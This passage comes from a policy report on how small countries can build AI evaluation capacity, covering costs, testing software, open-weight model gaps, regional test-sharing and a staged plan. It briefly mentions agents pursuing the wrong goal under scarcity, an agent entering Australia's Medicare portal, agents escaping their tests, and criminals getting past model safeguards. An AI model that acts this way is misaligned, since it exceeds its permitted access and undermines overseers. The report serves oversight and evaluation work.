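The largest open-weight models also need better hardware than a $9,000 computer. Ireri and colleagues estimate that suitable clusters cost $40,000 to $300,000 or more, even refurbished. With fees of about $1,200 per clinic test, the cheapest cluster would take more than thirty tests to pay for itself. An institute might still want its own cluster so that confidential material stays in the building, or so that no foreign government can switch the cluster off. Otherwise it makes more sense to rent computers or share them with other countries.

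Ireri and colleagues suggest several other savings. One is to use a small model for routine work and pass only difficult cases to an expensive one. Another is quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely. A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16 bits per parameter, but 35 gigabytes at four bits. The compressed copy may behave differently, so evaluators should test whichever version the clinics will use.

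The paper also recommends applying for computing grants from labs such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These could be very useful to a university, but a government institute should be careful about accepting free credits from a company whose models it tests. With model fees this low, the institute can probably pay for the clinic test out of its own budget.

### Tests that need no permission

AISI gives away Inspect, its software for building and running tests. An evaluator supplies the questions, the tools the model may use and the rules for scoring. Inspect then runs the test and records the results, so another team can repeat the test with a different model or language. Several other national institutes use Inspect, including the American one, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Singapore's testing software, Moonshot, is also free.

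These programs save months of engineering, but they don't supply the test's assumptions. Ireri and colleagues warn that an agent that is helpful in a stable test environment may pursue the wrong goal when data or resources suddenly run short. A Kenyan evaluator testing the clinic assistant would have to add the missing laboratory result and the broken connection to the test. If the evaluator ran only ready-made tests, the institutes and universities that wrote them would in effect have chosen Kenya's threat model.

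A small institute can test open-weight models without asking a lab for access. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

A bank can use the gap to estimate how long it has to prepare. If a lab announces a closed model that can break into a certain kind of server, criminals may be able to download a similar model four to seven months later. A bank whose engineers repair ten flaws a week could repair roughly 170 to 300 in that time. This estimate is rough because AISI's latest figure comes from two models, and a sudden jump such as Mythos could take longer to match. Criminals could also get past the safeguards on a closed model, which would leave the bank less time.

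The institute should also test open-weight models because they may be the ones people actually use. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects their low cost and easy access to speed up their use around the world, and notes that they are difficult to control after release. A clinic or local bank in a poorer country may well choose one because it is cheap.

But an institute that tested only open-weight models would miss several things:

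- It wouldn't see what the newest closed models can do, or whether the gap is the same for biology or for speaking Swahili.
- It couldn't check the safeguards around closed models, such as the classifiers that block hacking requests to Fable 5.
- It would learn nothing directly about unreleased models, including agents like the one that entered Australia's Medicare portal.

Once a closed model is on sale, an institute can partly fill the second gap by testing it as an ordinary customer. The company might change the model without notice or suspend an account that sends hundreds of suspicious requests, so evaluators should record the date and exact version, and arrange permission in advance where they can.

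### Who chooses the threat model when countries share tests

An African Union institute, which Orembo and Segun and colleagues have proposed, could pool scarce specialists and computers. If all 55 member states paid $100,000 a year, it would have $5.5 million a year, about as much as Australia's institute. The members would choose the threat model, probably through a board. Agreeing on one could be difficult, since Morocco's government gives safety much more attention than Zambia's does. Donors could also affect the choice. Britain and Canada supported one author's contribution to the paper by Ireri and colleagues. Nothing suggests that this influenced the argument, but an institute that relied on foreign grants might find it easier to raise money for testing biological weapons risks than for testing clinic assistants.

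In a Southeast Asian network, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam could write tests about their own payment services and health systems, and Singapore could use its experience to help run them. The members would formally choose the threat model together, but Singapore would probably have the most influence because it has the software and trained staff. Giving each member responsibility for one category of harm, as Adan and colleagues propose for the International Network, would spread that influence.

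The Network's joint tests divide the work among members with very different budgets. In the 2025 test of agents, Singapore and its partners chose the subjects, but most of the tasks came from public English benchmarks. Researchers who weren't thinking about Kenya or India therefore shaped much of the threat model. Non-members such as Brazil and India had no vote on the subjects.

Relying on another country's results is the cheapest option, but that country then chooses the threat model. AISI studies subjects including cyberattacks, safeguards, autonomous systems and how AI could influence people's views. Its findings on whether a model can help make a biological weapon would be useful to almost any government. But a finding that a safeguard works in English is much weaker evidence that it will work for a bank in Hyderabad whose customers write in Telugu.

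A government that accepts a foreign institute's test results should ask which version of the model the institute tested, whether the model's safeguards were on, which languages and tools the institute tried, and whether it had to leave anything out of the published report. The government would have a stronger claim to those details if it offered something in return, such as good tests in languages the institute can't cover.

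### A staged plan for a small country

A government with few specialists could start with three evaluators. At the rates in the budget above, their salaries would cost $180,000 a year. Two tests as large as the clinic test would add about $67,000, since the evaluators would do the engineering and the second test could reuse the computer. The total would be around $250,000 a year, about a twentieth of Australia's budget.

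In the first few months, the evaluators would list the AI systems that hospitals, banks and ministries already use or plan to buy. They would choose the one that could do the most harm if it failed, write down how that might happen, and agree with the responsible ministry on what test result would stop the purchase. Then they would run the test. In the same year, the ministry should run the one-day switch-off described earlier.

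The second year would be a good time to start sharing tests with neighbouring countries. Swahili speakers live in several East African countries, so each government would waste effort by translating the same cases separately. The countries could also take turns running tests and check a sample of each other's grades.

| Test | Who should run it | Reason | Who acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
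| Clinic assistant with missing information | The country itself | The result depends on local nurses, patients and power supplies | Health ministry |
| A day without a foreign model | The country itself | Only the people running a service can safely switch it off | The ministry or bank that uses the model |
| Open-weight model against a copy of a payments server | The country and its banks, with help from a regional group | Banks know their own systems, but many use the same software | Central bank |
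| Mobile-money fraud by agents | A regional group | Neighbouring countries have similar services and languages | Phone companies and their regulators |
| Refusal of harmful requests in local languages | A regional group | Translators and graders can serve several countries | Government buyers |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | AISI or another large institute | The work needs rare specialists and strict security | Health and security agencies |
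| Loss of control in unreleased models | The labs and the few institutes with access | Most governments can't get the models | National cybersecurity agency |

The agencies named in the table for the last two tests would probably have no influence over the model's release, but they could still prepare. If AISI found that a new model gave substantial help with a pathogen, a health ministry could check its laboratories and emergency supplies. A cybersecurity agency could look for unusual activity on government websites after a warning about agents that escape their tests.

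The evaluators should repeat the clinic test whenever the seller changes the underlying model, and the purchase contract should include the cost. At $18,000 each, four repeats a year would cost $72,000, so a ministry might ask the seller to limit these changes to two a year, except for urgent security repairs.
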